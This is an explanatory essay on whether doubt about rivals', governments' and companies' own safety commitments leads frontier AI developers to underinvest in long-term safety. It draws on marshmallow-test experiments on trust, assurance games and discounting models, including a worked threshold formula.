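# Unreliable Commitments and AI Developers' Investment in Long-Term Safety

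## The claim and the terms it uses

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They spend part of their money and staff time on safety, which includes testing models before release, guarding them against theft and misuse, and studying how people might keep much more capable successors under control. Some of this work protects the company within months, while some brings benefits only years later, and only if rival companies also hold back and governments do what they said they would.

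In 2026 the people running these companies began to discuss that dependence publicly. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). In September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Pacing, as this is now called, means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up.

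AI developers may spend less on long-term safety when they doubt that commitments will be kept. A study of children suggests this by analogy. In *Rational snacking*, Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) found that children gave up sooner on waiting for a promised second marshmallow after an adult had let them down. But a company has a board, shareholders and lawyers, and may not respond as a young child does, so the analogy needs testing.

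### The claim in four steps

1. Much safety work pays off late.
2. Part of that late payoff depends on what others do.
3. Others' promises about what they will do are doubtful.
4. So a developer reasonably gives the payoff less weight, and spends less to get it.

Safety work takes money and time early, while its rewards come later. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists spending on data curation, testing and research into social effects, as well as lost time where being first is worth a lot. The rewards, such as a good reputation and avoided lawsuits, matter to a company that looks far enough ahead to count them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when the harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Delay therefore weakens the case for spending on safety even when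 everyone keeps their commitments.

Dependence on others is easiest to see in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that each choose how fast to develop. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If only one firm pauses, it gives up income and is still exposed to the disaster.

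*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, argues that a company cannot credibly promise to maintain its safety standards without outside enforcement because, even if its managers are sincere, shareholders will press them to cut corners once a competitor gains ground. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a report by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, which found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful. This finding is evidence that companies go back on such commitments, but not that their rivals had been relying on them.

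Trust can also make a company spend less on safety, which makes the conclusion in the last step less secure. If a rival's safety research protects everybody, a developer that is confident the rival will do it can save its own money. Askell and colleagues note this exception, saying that more trust lowers the incentive to cooperate when each side does best by doing the opposite of the other. The claim therefore requires that one developer's safety work be worth more when others do such work too.

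### Whose promises

Three different promises are at issue, and a developer may believe one while doubting another.

Rivals promise to hold back or to keep to a common standard. Often they make a conditional commitment, which is a promise to act in a stated way only if a stated condition holds, such as rivals doing the same.

Governments promise to make rules, to enforce them and to keep them in place long enough to have an effect. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government. President Trump rescinded it. A company that plans its safety work around such a rule has to guess who will win the next election as well as how the technology will develop.

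The developer also makes promises about its own future conduct. A safety team that starts a five-year project relies on whoever runs the company in year five to act on the results, even if that means delaying a product. Anthropic (2026) describes one attempt to settle this in advance. The company hoped that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework it has since revised, would compel it to treat important safeguards as requirements for training and launching new models. A developer may doubt that it will keep such promises even if it trusts its rivals. It then has little reason to invest in long-term safety work, much as someone who expects to stop going to the gym by March has little reason to buy an annual pass in January.

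### Impatience, doubt and kinds of promise

Delay of gratification means giving up a smaller reward now to get a larger one later. Discounting means valuing a reward less because it comes later. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses sums of money to show how much discounting can vary. Someone who prefers $54 now to $55 in 117 days is hardly impatient, while someone who prefers $11 now to $30 in a week discounts steeply.

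But two people might take the $11 for different reasons. One wants lunch now, and the other suspects that the person offering the $30 will have left town by next week. Both discount the later payment, and their choice alone doesn't show why. We could separate the two reasons by giving the $30 to a friend they both trust, who would pay it out on the day it is due. The person who doubted the offer would then have a reason to wait, while the person who wants lunch now would still have the same reason to take the $11.

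Economists often express the risk of losing a reward as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a promised reward is lost before it arrives. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* discount on both grounds. They value later profits less because they are later, and less again because a disaster may end the business first. (The hazard in that model is the disaster itself. A broken promise matters there through what it does to the disaster risk and to the balance between the firms.)

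A credible promise is one that others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep even when doing so becomes burdensome. When the only baker in a village promises to replace any stale loaf, her customers believe her because she would lose far more than a loaf by refusing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a need for credible commitments when people must act jointly but cannot trust one of the parties to do its part, whether because of its incentives or its incompetence. For example, a developer may think a rival is sincere and still doubt that it can keep its models secure.

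A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that penalizes breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible, like a savings account that pays out only in December. A voluntary pledge is a public promise that the law neither requires nor enforces, such as the commitments AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), AI companies design such commitments, define the risks and judge for themselves whether they have met the standard. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored how the companies carried out the 2023 commitments and concluded that future ones need public verification, meaning a way for people outside a company to check that it is keeping its promise.

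A pledge starts to work as a commitment device when there is a penalty for breaking it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race in which developers who pledge to act safely and then don't can be slowed down as punishment, while developers who never made the pledge go unpunished.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Two cafés on the same street would both like to close at six. Each earns more by staying open late, whether or not the other closes, so both stay open and share the same customers over longer hours. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they both cooperated. Defecting means serving oneself at the expense of the joint result, which for an AI developer means cutting back on safety to move faster.

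In an assurance game, also called the stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. For example, suppose two friends have agreed to carry a wardrobe upstairs. Each is glad to come if the other does, but would rather stay home than turn up alone.

A guarantee that the other café will close does not persuade a café owner to close, but a friend will get out of bed after a text saying the other is already on the stairs. The claim about doubtful promises therefore applies only if developers are in a position like that of the friends. If they are in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, they will cut safety even if they trust their rivals completely, so distrust does not explain the cuts. However, Askell and colleagues point out that when the same companies interact repeatedly, the threat of retaliation and the prospect of reciprocity can make a prisoner's dilemma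 resemble a stag hunt.

Journalists tend to use the better-known name, the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but that any company or country slowing alone risks defeat. That description also fits the wardrobe example, because it leaves open what a company would do if it knew the others were slowing. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Hassabis answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, and added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

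Those answers fit an assurance game, though giving them on a stage doesn't commit anyone to acting on them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from the exchange and model how a firm's choice depends on the size of the risk. When the risk is low relative to the profits from continuing, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, the firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise argue that the race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma.

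### Rational for the company, good for the world

In the four steps, "reasonably" means reasonably from the company's own point of view. A choice that is reasonable for the company may still be bad for the world, because many of the harms fall on people other than the company and its customers. In an example from Askell and colleagues, a biased tool for deciding who stays in jail before trial is more likely to hurt defendants than the courts that bought it. Future generations cannot penalise a company at all. Even a developer that fully trusted its rivals and every government would probably spend less on safety than the world would want, so removing doubt about their commitments would close only part of the gap.

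Cooperation between companies is not always good for the public. A price war hurts the companies in it but helps their customers, which is why antitrust law prohibits companies from agreeing to end one. Antitrust law also complicates some safety agreements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that some forms of coordination on pacing are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

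### Spending that pays alone and spending that needs company

Preventing misuse of its own product is the clearest case of safety spending that benefits a company whatever its competitors do. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on safeguards to block help with chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers that automatically filter what users type and what the model writes. It later reported that it had managed this alone and at reasonable cost. Such safeguards protect a company's reputation and lower its risk of lawsuits even if no competitor follows. The public benefits less, because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* observes of security in general, one company's strong measures offer limited protection if competitors deploy vulnerable systems that bad actors can use instead.

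A pause lies at the other extreme. Its benefit is time. Amodei argues that an extra year or two of alignment research (work on making models act as people intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A company that pauses alone can still do research, but it cannot give the world that extra time, because its rivals continue to develop more capable models.

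Many measures fall in between. Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from the most capable state spies depends more on a government than on rivals. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strictest security standard is "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Amodei's plan for pacing combines different types of measures. Anthropic has committed on its own to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices. Limits on the rate of progress depend on coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the broadest step also requires authoritarian governments to join.

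This difference makes the claim testable. An impatient developer should neglect all work whose benefits arrive late, including work whose benefits it could secure by itself. A developer that merely distrusts others should keep the filters and any long-range research it can benefit from alone, and cut back on work that needs others to join. It might move money from one kind of work to the other without reducing its safety budget.

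### Who has made the argument

Nobody appears to have published all four steps, together with the waiting experiments, as a single argument. The argument is an inference that combines developmental psychology, the economics of discounting, the game theory of races, and the record of how companies and governments have kept or broken their promises.

Askell and colleagues come closest to this claim. They argue that rivalry can lead AI companies to underinvest in safety, and they identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, which they define as the probability a company assigns to the others cooperating. The other four are a large gain if everyone cooperates, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain from exploiting companies that cooperate, and a large shared loss if no one cooperates. Their framework does not depend on the delay between spending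 and reward, and they do not draw on the experiments with children.

*Racing to Ruin* discusses both delay and trust, but trust there means believing that a rival is rational enough to stop, which is not quite the same as believing that it keeps its word. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* draws on delay discounting and the marshmallow experiments to study AI, but it examines whether models take immediate rewards, not how the companies that train them spend their money.

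## What experiments show about trust and waiting

Between 1967 and 1973 the psychologist Walter Mischel tested preschoolers at Stanford University's Bing Nursery School, as UCLA Anderson Review's *New Study Disavows Marshmallow Test's Predictive Powers* recounts. An adult offered each child a treat and left the room. The child could eat it straight away, or get two by waiting until the adult came back. Most gave in, and in one early experiment three quarters of the children failed to hold out, and they lasted a little under six minutes on average.

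For decades psychologists mostly attributed these differences to self-control, which varies between children and improves with age. But the second treat was only a stranger's promise. A child who expects the stranger to break that promise has no reason to leave a marshmallow uneaten for a quarter of an hour, however much self-control the child has.

### Two promises, kept or broken

Kidd and colleagues tested whether that second explanation plays any part. They recruited 28 children aged from three and a half to nearly six and assigned them at random to two groups of 14, matched for age and sex. Each child began with an art project, decorating a slip of paper for a cup. A researcher put a jar of well-used crayons on the table and said the child could use those now or wait while she fetched a new set of supplies. She then left for two and a half minutes.

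For one group, the experimenter came back with a rotating tray full of art materials. For the other, she came back with nothing, apologised, said she had made a mistake and there were no other supplies, and helped the child open the jar of old crayons. She then offered the child one small sticker now or better ones later, and again she either brought the better ones (large stickers that the child's parent had secretly picked out) or apologised.

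To make sure every child would wait both times, the researchers had closed the crayon jar very tightly and superglued the small sticker inside its envelope. Each of the 28 children therefore saw either two promises kept or two broken.

The same researcher then offered each child one marshmallow now, or two if the child could wait for her to get more from the other room. She stayed away until the child tasted the marshmallow or 15 minutes had passed. Children who had seen her keep her promises waited an average of 12 minutes and 2 seconds, compared with 3 minutes and 2 seconds for those who had seen her break them. Nine of the 14 children in the first group lasted the full 15 minutes, as did one of the 14 in the second. The real gap is probably wider, because the time limit cut short the waits of ten children, nine of them in the first group.

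In Popular Science's *New Version of Classic Marshmallow Experiment Upends Original Conclusions*, Kidd recalled that one child in the second group asked whether there really were more marshmallows and added, "You better have other marshmallows."

Random assignment means that the two groups should have started with about the same self-control, so a difference in self-control is unlikely to explain a nine-minute gap. The two people who timed the first lick or bite from video did not know which group a child belonged to, but the researcher in the room did, because she had just kept or broken the promises herself. She may have made the marshmallow offer a little less convincingly to the children she had let down.

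It is harder to tell which group's behaviour changed, because Kidd and colleagues had no third group that met the researcher without seeing a promise kept or broken. Instead, they compared their results with older studies, in which similar children waited about six minutes, and concluded that reliability had doubled the wait and unreliability had halved it. But the older studies were done decades earlier and used a different procedure, in which the adult first taught the children that ringing a bell would bring her back. Kidd and colleagues left this step out because it would have told the children something about the researcher's reliability.

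### Repeating it with more children

According to the University of Rochester's *Delaying Gratification Depends as Much on Nurture as on Nature*, the researchers thought the results so strong that statistical accuracy did not require a larger sample. They could fairly claim that the effect exists, but 14 children in each group is very few for estimating its size, and dramatic effects in small experiments often shrink when someone repeats the experiment.

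Pesch and Koenig (2018), in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, reused the crayons, stickers and marshmallow from the original experiment to test 75 three- and four-year-olds, 25 in each of three groups. The procedure for two of the groups closely followed the original. In both, the adult told the child that she really wanted the child to have the best supplies, and then either brought them or apologised for not bringing them.

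In the third group, she told the child before leaving the room that she did not want the child to have the best set, because she had saved it for herself. She then returned with a different set and let the child use it.

| Experiment | What the adult had done | Children | Mean wait | Waited all 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidd and colleagues | Kept both promises | 14 | 12 min 2 s | 64% |
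| Kidd and colleagues | Broke both and apologised | 14 | 3 min 2 s | 7% |
| Pesch and Koenig | Kept both promises | 25 | 12 min 14 s | 72% |
| Pesch and Koenig | Broke both and apologised | 25 | 8 min 55 s | 40% |
| Pesch and Koenig | Said she wanted the best for herself, then brought other supplies | 25 | 6 min 34 s | 28% |

Children who saw promises broken waited about nine minutes less than children who saw them kept in the first experiment, and a little over three minutes less in the second. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The children who saw promises kept behaved almost identically in the two experiments, so the gap was smaller in the second mostly because the other children waited longer.

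The bottom row doesn't establish that ill will does more damage than failure. Seven children lasted the full time in the third group, compared with ten in the second. Chance could easily produce that difference, and Pesch and Koenig report no test between the two groups. It is also unclear what the children in the third group were reacting to. They had heard an adult say she was putting herself first, but they had also seen her act slightly more kindly than she said she would. Pesch and Koenig think this mismatch between words and deeds may itself have reduced trust.

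The second group's result is more secure, and it may matter more for AI developers. The adult in that group had no bad intentions. She said she wanted the child to have the best supplies, went to look for them, and found none. The children still became less willing to wait for her. If companies respond in a similar way, seeing a rival fail could be enough to make a developer lose faith in the rival's commitment, even if the developer doesn't think the rival is dishonest.

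In a third experiment, reported by the news site Silicon Canals, researchers at the University of Michigan repeated the procedure in 2020 with 60 children aged three to five, using rooms in the children's own schools instead of a laboratory. Children again waited longer for a reliable adult, but the effect was smaller than Kidd and colleagues had found. It also differed between boys and girls, a difference that did not appear in either of the other two experiments.

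In all three experiments, which involved 163 children in total, reliability changed how long children waited, but the size of the effect varied. The best estimate is probably closer to the results of the later, larger experiments than to those of the famous one. All of this evidence comes from brief encounters. In the two experiments whose published figures appear above, one adult broke her word twice and made another promise minutes later. Nobody tested whether the children still distrusted her the following week, or whether they would have waited for a different adult. Companies deciding on safety spending have to judge promises from many parties over several years, and they can look up what those parties did before.

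### A separate dispute about later life

The marshmallow test's widely reported failure to replicate concerns whether waiting predicts later success, not whether trust affects waiting. Follow-up studies of the children Mischel tested had found that those who waited longer in preschool later scored higher on the SAT, the American college entrance test, and the task became famous as a predictor of success.

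*Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (Watts, Duncan and Quan, 2018) checked this with newer data, focusing on children whose mothers had not completed college. Each extra minute of waiting at age four was associated with achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at 15. That correlation was half as large as the original, and it fell by another two thirds after controlling for factors such as family background and early cognitive ability. According to Silicon Canals, most of the difference in achievement was between children who waited at least 20 seconds and those who didn't.

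Michaelson and Munakata (2020) were less pessimistic. In *Same Data Set, Different Conclusions*, they analysed the same data using the original studies' approach and found significant associations for three of the five outcomes they tested. According to Neuroscience News' *Is the marshmallow test still valid?*, the economist Fabian Kosse also re-examined the work and defended the original conclusion. A study published in 2024 followed 702 people to age 26. According to Silicon Canals' summary, almost all the links between early waiting and adult achievement, health and behaviour were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for childhood characteristics.

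The findings about later life don't show whether broken promises shorten a wait. Even if waiting at age four predicted nothing about adult life, children could still wait longer for an adult who keeps her word, just as commuters wait longer at a stop where the buses are reliable. The claim about AI developers depends on the effect of reliability on waiting, so the argument over later life doesn't affect it.

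Kidd and colleagues suggest that the original correlation between waiting and school performance may partly reflect how reliable children had found the world to be, since a child from a chaotic home might both eat the marshmallow early and do worse at school. Their experiment did not test this, because it only changed what children believed about one adult for one morning.

### Lost trust or lost crayons

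In *Delaying gratification depends on social trust*, Michaelson, de la Vega and colleagues (2013) raised a good objection to experiments of this kind. A researcher who breaks a promise about crayons also deprives the child of the crayons. This may disappoint the child, and disappointed people can find it harder to resist temptation. The children might have eaten the marshmallow early for that reason rather than because they doubted the adult.

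Kidd and colleagues had looked for this. They measured how much the children smiled, how contented they seemed and how much they fidgeted in the first 30 seconds alone with the marshmallow, and found no systematic difference between the groups. Pesch and Koenig asked children to circle a smiley face before and after the session, with the same result. (Their second rating came at the very end, when every child had received the second marshmallow, so it says little about how the children felt while they were waiting.)

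Better evidence comes from an experiment that took nothing away from the child. In a 2016 study by Michaelson and Munakata, which Pesch and Koenig describe, preschoolers saw an adult either lie about something she had done wrong or admit to it, and they were less willing to wait for the one who lied. Pesch and Koenig also found that children with the selfish adult, who did get new drawing supplies, still waited less than children whose adult had kept her promises.

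Michaelson and colleagues tried to remove lost rewards by testing adults on imaginary money. In their first experiment, 78 people recruited online read short descriptions of a trustworthy, an untrustworthy and a neutral character. They then answered 63 questions about which offer they would accept from each character, such as $40 now or $65 in 70 days. They chose to wait least often when the untrustworthy character made the offer.

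Participants in that experiment read all three descriptions and rated the characters for trustworthiness before answering, so they could have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. To address this, the researchers showed each participant in the second experiment only one character, with a computer-generated face that matched the description, and left the ratings until the end. Among the 138 people in the final analysis, those who dealt with the untrustworthy character again discounted later payments more steeply.

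Unlike the experiments with children described so far, these had a neutral condition, so they can separate the effect of a good reputation from that of a bad one. In the first, a bad reputation reduced waiting more than a good one increased it. In the second, a bad reputation clearly reduced waiting, but a good one made no detectable difference. Participants rated the neutral character roughly midway between the other two, so the difference did not arise because the untrustworthy character was more extreme. Michaelson and colleagues suggest a threshold below which further loss of trust matters a lot and above which extra trust matters little. If something similar holds for companies, breaking a safety pledge could reduce rival developers' patience more than keeping one would increase it.

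That "if" is uncertain because the money was hypothetical, participants earned a dollar or less for taking part, and the link between how trustworthy they found a character and how steeply they discounted was weak in the second experiment.

### Longer exposure to unreliable surroundings

An experiment that broke promises to a child for ten years would be hard to justify ethically. To study the effects of long exposure, researchers have to compare people whose lives have already differed, or improve people's surroundings and see what changes.

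*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of environmental disadvantage* (Felton, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) covered 28 articles on people under 18 who had chosen between smaller amounts of money now and larger amounts later. Children from poorer families tended to value the later money less, but the correlation was only 0.10, so family income accounted for about 1% of the variation. The links tended to be stronger for signs of a harsh or unpredictable home. The correlation was about 0.25 for corporal punishment in one study and 0.27 for household chaos in one wave of a study, although an earlier wave had found no significant link with chaos.

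Children would show roughly that pattern if they learned from experience whether later rewards arrive, but several other causes could also produce it. For example, parents who find it hard to wait may run more chaotic homes and also pass on genes that make their children impatient. Felton and colleagues note that the studies they reviewed did not rule this out. They also found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. None of the 28 articles measured whether anyone had broken a promise to the child.

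Causation may instead run from patience to trust. *Temporal discounting mediates the relationship between socio-economic status and social trust* hypothesizes that people who discount the future less become more trusting as a result. A survey that finds a correlation between trust and patience cannot show which causes the other.

The largest attempt to change trust outside a laboratory took place in rural Bangladesh. For *Community Trust Reduces Myopic Decisions of Low-Income Individuals* (2017), Jachimowicz, Chafik and colleagues worked with two development organisations, BRAC and The Hunger Project, in 121 union councils, the smallest units of rural government. In 61 of them, the organisations spent two years training local volunteers to act as go-betweens with the council and help residents get public services, and giving residents a say in decisions such as who received benefits. The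 other 60 councils were the comparison group.

Afterwards the researchers surveyed 1,447 people. Trust in the community averaged 3.45 on a five-point scale in the councils with the programme and 3.31 in the others. People in the first group also discounted later payments less. These differences are modest, and the researchers had no survey from before the programme to check that the two sets of councils had started out alike. The programme may also have made people more willing to accept later payments in ways that had little to do with trust. Someone who now receives a benefit she is entitled to has less reason to take the first money on offer, whether or not she trusts her neighbours.

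Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that a person choosing between money now and money later has two worries, whether the later money will come and whether she can afford to wait for it. They explain the result by saying that trust in neighbours eases the second worry, because neighbours will help in a bad month. They do not say that people came to believe in later payments. The programme did not change how much people trusted others in general, which is the kind of trust the researchers connect with the first worry.

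In a smaller study, the same researchers had asked 285 Americans to imagine choosing between $100 today and $150 in a year, and 116 said their finances constrained the choice. People who felt constrained were more likely to take the $100, and once the researchers accounted for this, income made no further difference.

This makes the Bangladesh experiment weaker support for the claim about AI developers than its size suggests. The programme raised one kind of trust and also made people more patient, but probably by making them feel safer rather than by making a promise more believable. The equivalent for a developer would be secure funding. A company that may run out of money before its next investment round might neglect long-term safety even if it believes everything its rivals say.

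### Waiting for a partner

So far, the promise has come from an adult who hands out rewards. That adult resembles a government promising to reward or protect careful companies more than a rival company, which is also waiting and has its own temptations.

Some researchers have built this into the marshmallow test by testing children in pairs. In a 2020 experiment, Koomen, Grueneisen and Herrmann gave pairs of five- and six-year-olds in Germany and Kenya a treat each and put them in separate rooms, where they could not talk to each other. Each child got a second treat only if both waited.

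The paired test is an assurance game, like the one between the two friends with the wardrobe, and it is riskier than the ordinary test. In the ordinary test, a child who waits gets the second treat as long as the adult is honest. If six children in ten can hold out, a child who waits in the paired test gets it only six times in ten.

Children in the paired test waited more reliably than children who took the test alone, although a child who cared only about those odds would have waited less. Results in a third version, the dependence condition, fell in between. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Research in Psychological Science* attributes the extra waiting partly to the children's reliance on their partners and partly to the sense of commitment that came with it.

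This result is awkward for the claim about AI developers, since it suggests that depending on someone else can make people more willing to wait, even without a promise, because they don't want to be the one who spoils it. But the children had no particular reason to distrust their partners, so the experiment did not test what happens when a partner looks unreliable. A child who waits in vain also keeps the first treat and loses only some time, whereas a developer that holds back while its rival races ahead may lose customers and investors as well.

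In *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?*, Koomen, Waddington and colleagues (2025) went on to vary what the partner said. They tested 66 children aged five and six in north-west England over video calls, with favourite treats that the children's parents had put out. The partner was a recording of a boy with a cookie in front of him, but the researcher talked to him as if he were live. Half of the children heard him say, "I promise I won't eat this cookie," and the other half heard, "I think I will eat this cookie." Then he disappeared from the screen for ten minutes.

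Children who heard the promise waited 403 seconds on average, and those who heard the other statement waited 229. Pets, siblings and bad connections interrupted 18 of the children. Among the 48 who had no interruptions, the gap was wider, with averages of 451 and 220 seconds.

This experiment is the closest of those with children to the situation of two developers watching each other. The boy was a stranger with no record of keeping promises, and the only penalty for breaking this one would have been losing his own second treat. What he said still changed how long the children waited by almost three minutes.

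The experiment does not show that the promise itself added three minutes, because the comparison partner more or less announced that he was going to eat. Koomen and colleagues treat "I think" as a child's way of expressing uncertainty, but a five-year-old could easily have heard a plan. The promise may have encouraged one group, the announcement may have discouraged the other, or both may have happened. Koomen and colleagues expect that children whose partner said nothing about whether he would eat would wait for a time somewhere in between, but they did not test this.

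The effect also varied with age. Younger children who heard the promise were more likely to last the full ten minutes, but the partner's words made no difference among older children. Koomen and colleagues suggest that older children have experienced more broken promises and have learned that a commitment can change and that "I think I will" does not always mean "I will".

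## When it is rational to discount a doubtful promise

The less someone will have left if a promise fails, the more they need to trust it before waiting makes sense. A company may therefore need more trust than a child promised a second treat, because the child keeps the first treat if the promise fails, while the company may lose its place in the market.

### How much trust is enough

Let *A* be the value of the reward available now, and *B* the value of the larger reward promised for later. Someone who waits gets *B* with probability *p*, the chance that the promiser delivers. Otherwise they get only a fallback worth *F*. Whatever comes later also counts for less because of the delay, so we multiply it by *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for impatience alone. (Doubt is already in *p*, and putting it into *d* as well would count it twice.) Waiting is the better choice when

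*d*[*pB* + (1 − *p*)*F*] > *A*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold, which is the level of trust that waiting has to beat:

*p*\* = (*A*/*d* − *F*) / (*B* − *F*)

For illustration, suppose *A* = 1, *B* = 2 and *d* = 0.8. A child who keeps the first treat whatever happens has *F* = 1, so the threshold is (1.25 − 1)/(2 − 1), or 0.25. That child should wait even for an adult who probably won't deliver. A company that loses most of its market position by waiting in vain might have *F* = 0.2, which gives a threshold of (1.25 − 0.2)/(2 − 0.2), or about 0.58.

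The two are equally patient and have the same offer, but the company needs more than twice as much trust. Raising the prize *B* from 2 to 4 would lower the company's threshold to about 0.28.

### Learning from broken promises

A simple way to model how trust changes with experience is to count kept and broken promises. Suppose someone starts as if they had seen three promises kept and one broken, so they put the chance that the next one will be kept at three in four. Statisticians call this a Beta(3,1) belief. Each kept promise adds one to the first number, and each broken promise adds one to the second. From this starting point, two broken promises lead to Beta(3,3), which lowers the estimate to 0.50, while two kept promises lead to Beta(5,1), which raises it to 0.83.

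| Experience | Trust | Child (threshold 0.25) | Company (threshold 0.58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two promises kept | 0.83 | Waits | Waits |
| None yet | 0.75 | Waits | Waits |
| Two promises broken | 0.50 | Waits | Takes the reward now |

With these numbers, two broken promises should change the company's choice but not the child's. Yet in the experiment by Kidd and colleagues, nearly all the children who had seen two broken promises stopped waiting early. Either the numbers are wrong for those children, or the children feared something besides missing the second marshmallow.

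The children may also have feared losing the first marshmallow. An adult who has twice had to apologise for a mistake might come back and say that the marshmallow was a mistake too. With trust at 0.50, a child should stop waiting once *F* drops below 0.5, which means the child thinks they would more likely than not lose the first treat as well if the promise failed. Children with this fear would have been in a position much more like the company's, and the analogy would be better than it looks in the table.

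Alternatively, the children's initial trust may have been easy to change, since they had only just met the researcher. A Beta(3,1) belief carries the weight of four past promises. If a child's belief had the same mean of 0.75 but the weight of only one promise, two broken promises would lower the mean to 0.25, exactly the child's threshold.

Waiting may also have been harder than *d* = 0.8 implies. Medical Xpress (2012) describes children who bit the underside of the marshmallow and put it back so that it looked untouched, and a boy who sat on his. If the effort of waiting lowered *d* to two thirds, the threshold would rise to 0.50. In Pesch and Koenig's experiment, four-year-olds waited about 644 seconds on average and three-year-olds about 457, and this difference remained after the researchers controlled for how the adult had behaved.

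We can't tell from the waiting times which explanation is right. The children in Pesch and Koenig's experiment were probably judging the adult's motives as well as whether she brought new supplies. They waited less for the selfish adult than for the one who kept her promises, even though the selfish adult did bring new supplies.

### Promises that can fail at any time

The threshold formula assumes that a promise succeeds or fails once, but a promise that runs for years can fail in any of them. The hazard rate measures this ongoing risk. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, give the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen on a bush that a flock of crows may strip first. If the crows are equally likely to arrive at any moment, the bird should discount the fruit at a constant rate equal to the hazard rate.

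If a promise has a constant hazard rate λ, the probability that it still holds after *t* years is e^(−λt). At a hazard rate of 10% a year, that probability is 61% after five years and 37% after ten. If we keep *d* at 0.8 for simplicity, the company above should hold back for a promise due in five years but not for one due in six.

A constant yearly risk that a promise will be broken produces exponential discounting, in which each extra year of delay reduces the promise's value by the same percentage. But experiments usually find that people discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. This pattern is called hyperbolic discounting. It is commonly written as 1/(1 + *kt*), where *t* is the delay and a larger *k* means steeper discounting.

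In 1998 Peter Sozou proposed an explanation that doesn't require people to be irrational. They may not know the hazard rate. Suppose a developer thinks a government's promise is equally likely to be reliable, with a hazard of 5% a year, or unreliable, with a hazard of 50%. On average across the two possibilities, the first year of delay cuts the promise's chance of surviving by 22%, but the eleventh cuts it by only about 5%, because a promise that has lasted ten years is almost certainly reliable.

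Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016) show in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* that the match can be exact. If someone's uncertainty about the hazard follows an exponential distribution with mean *k*, the average probability that the reward is still available after a delay *t* is 1/(1 + *kt*). *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's hypothesis explains discounting entirely by doubt about getting the reward, without any dislike of waiting.

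Doubt is easy to mistake for a lack of self-control. *Hyperbolic discounting in the absence of credibility* (Cavatorta and Groom, 2019) models a person whose impatience is constant but who doubts that an experimenter will pay in full. Her measured discount rate starts at her true impatience plus the average rate at which she expects the payment to shrink. As the delay grows, it falls towards her true impatience plus the lowest rate of shrinkage she thinks possible. An experimenter who knows the money is safe will conclude that she is biased towards the present. Someone watching a developer neglect long-term safety could likewise call it short-sighted when it only doubts that a promise will be kept.

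Dasgupta and Maskin raise a serious objection to Sozou's theory as an account of why people change their minds. In February most people would rather do seven hours of tax paperwork on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches they are tempted to put it off. Under Sozou's theory, people who don't know the hazard should instead become more patient as the date gets closer, because each month in which nothing goes wrong is evidence that the hazard is low.

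The objection suggests a way to test the claim about AI developers. If a company doubts a promise only because it doesn't know how likely the promise is to be broken each year, it should become more willing to wait with every year the promise holds. If the company starts a five-year safety project and cuts it in year three, with no bad news about anyone's promises, this kind of doubt doesn't explain the cut.

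### When to give up

A threshold applied only at the start also can't explain why a child waits three minutes and then eats the marshmallow. *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* (McGuire and Kable, 2013) explains this through uncertainty about how long the wait will be. Someone waiting for a bus that runs every ten minutes has less time left with each minute that passes. But the longer someone has waited to hear back about a job, the longer the remaining wait is likely to be, so it makes sense to wait for a while and then give up.

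McGuire and Kable found that in several everyday situations, people predict a longer remaining wait the longer they have already waited. They built this into a simple model that accounts for differences between children in the marshmallow test.

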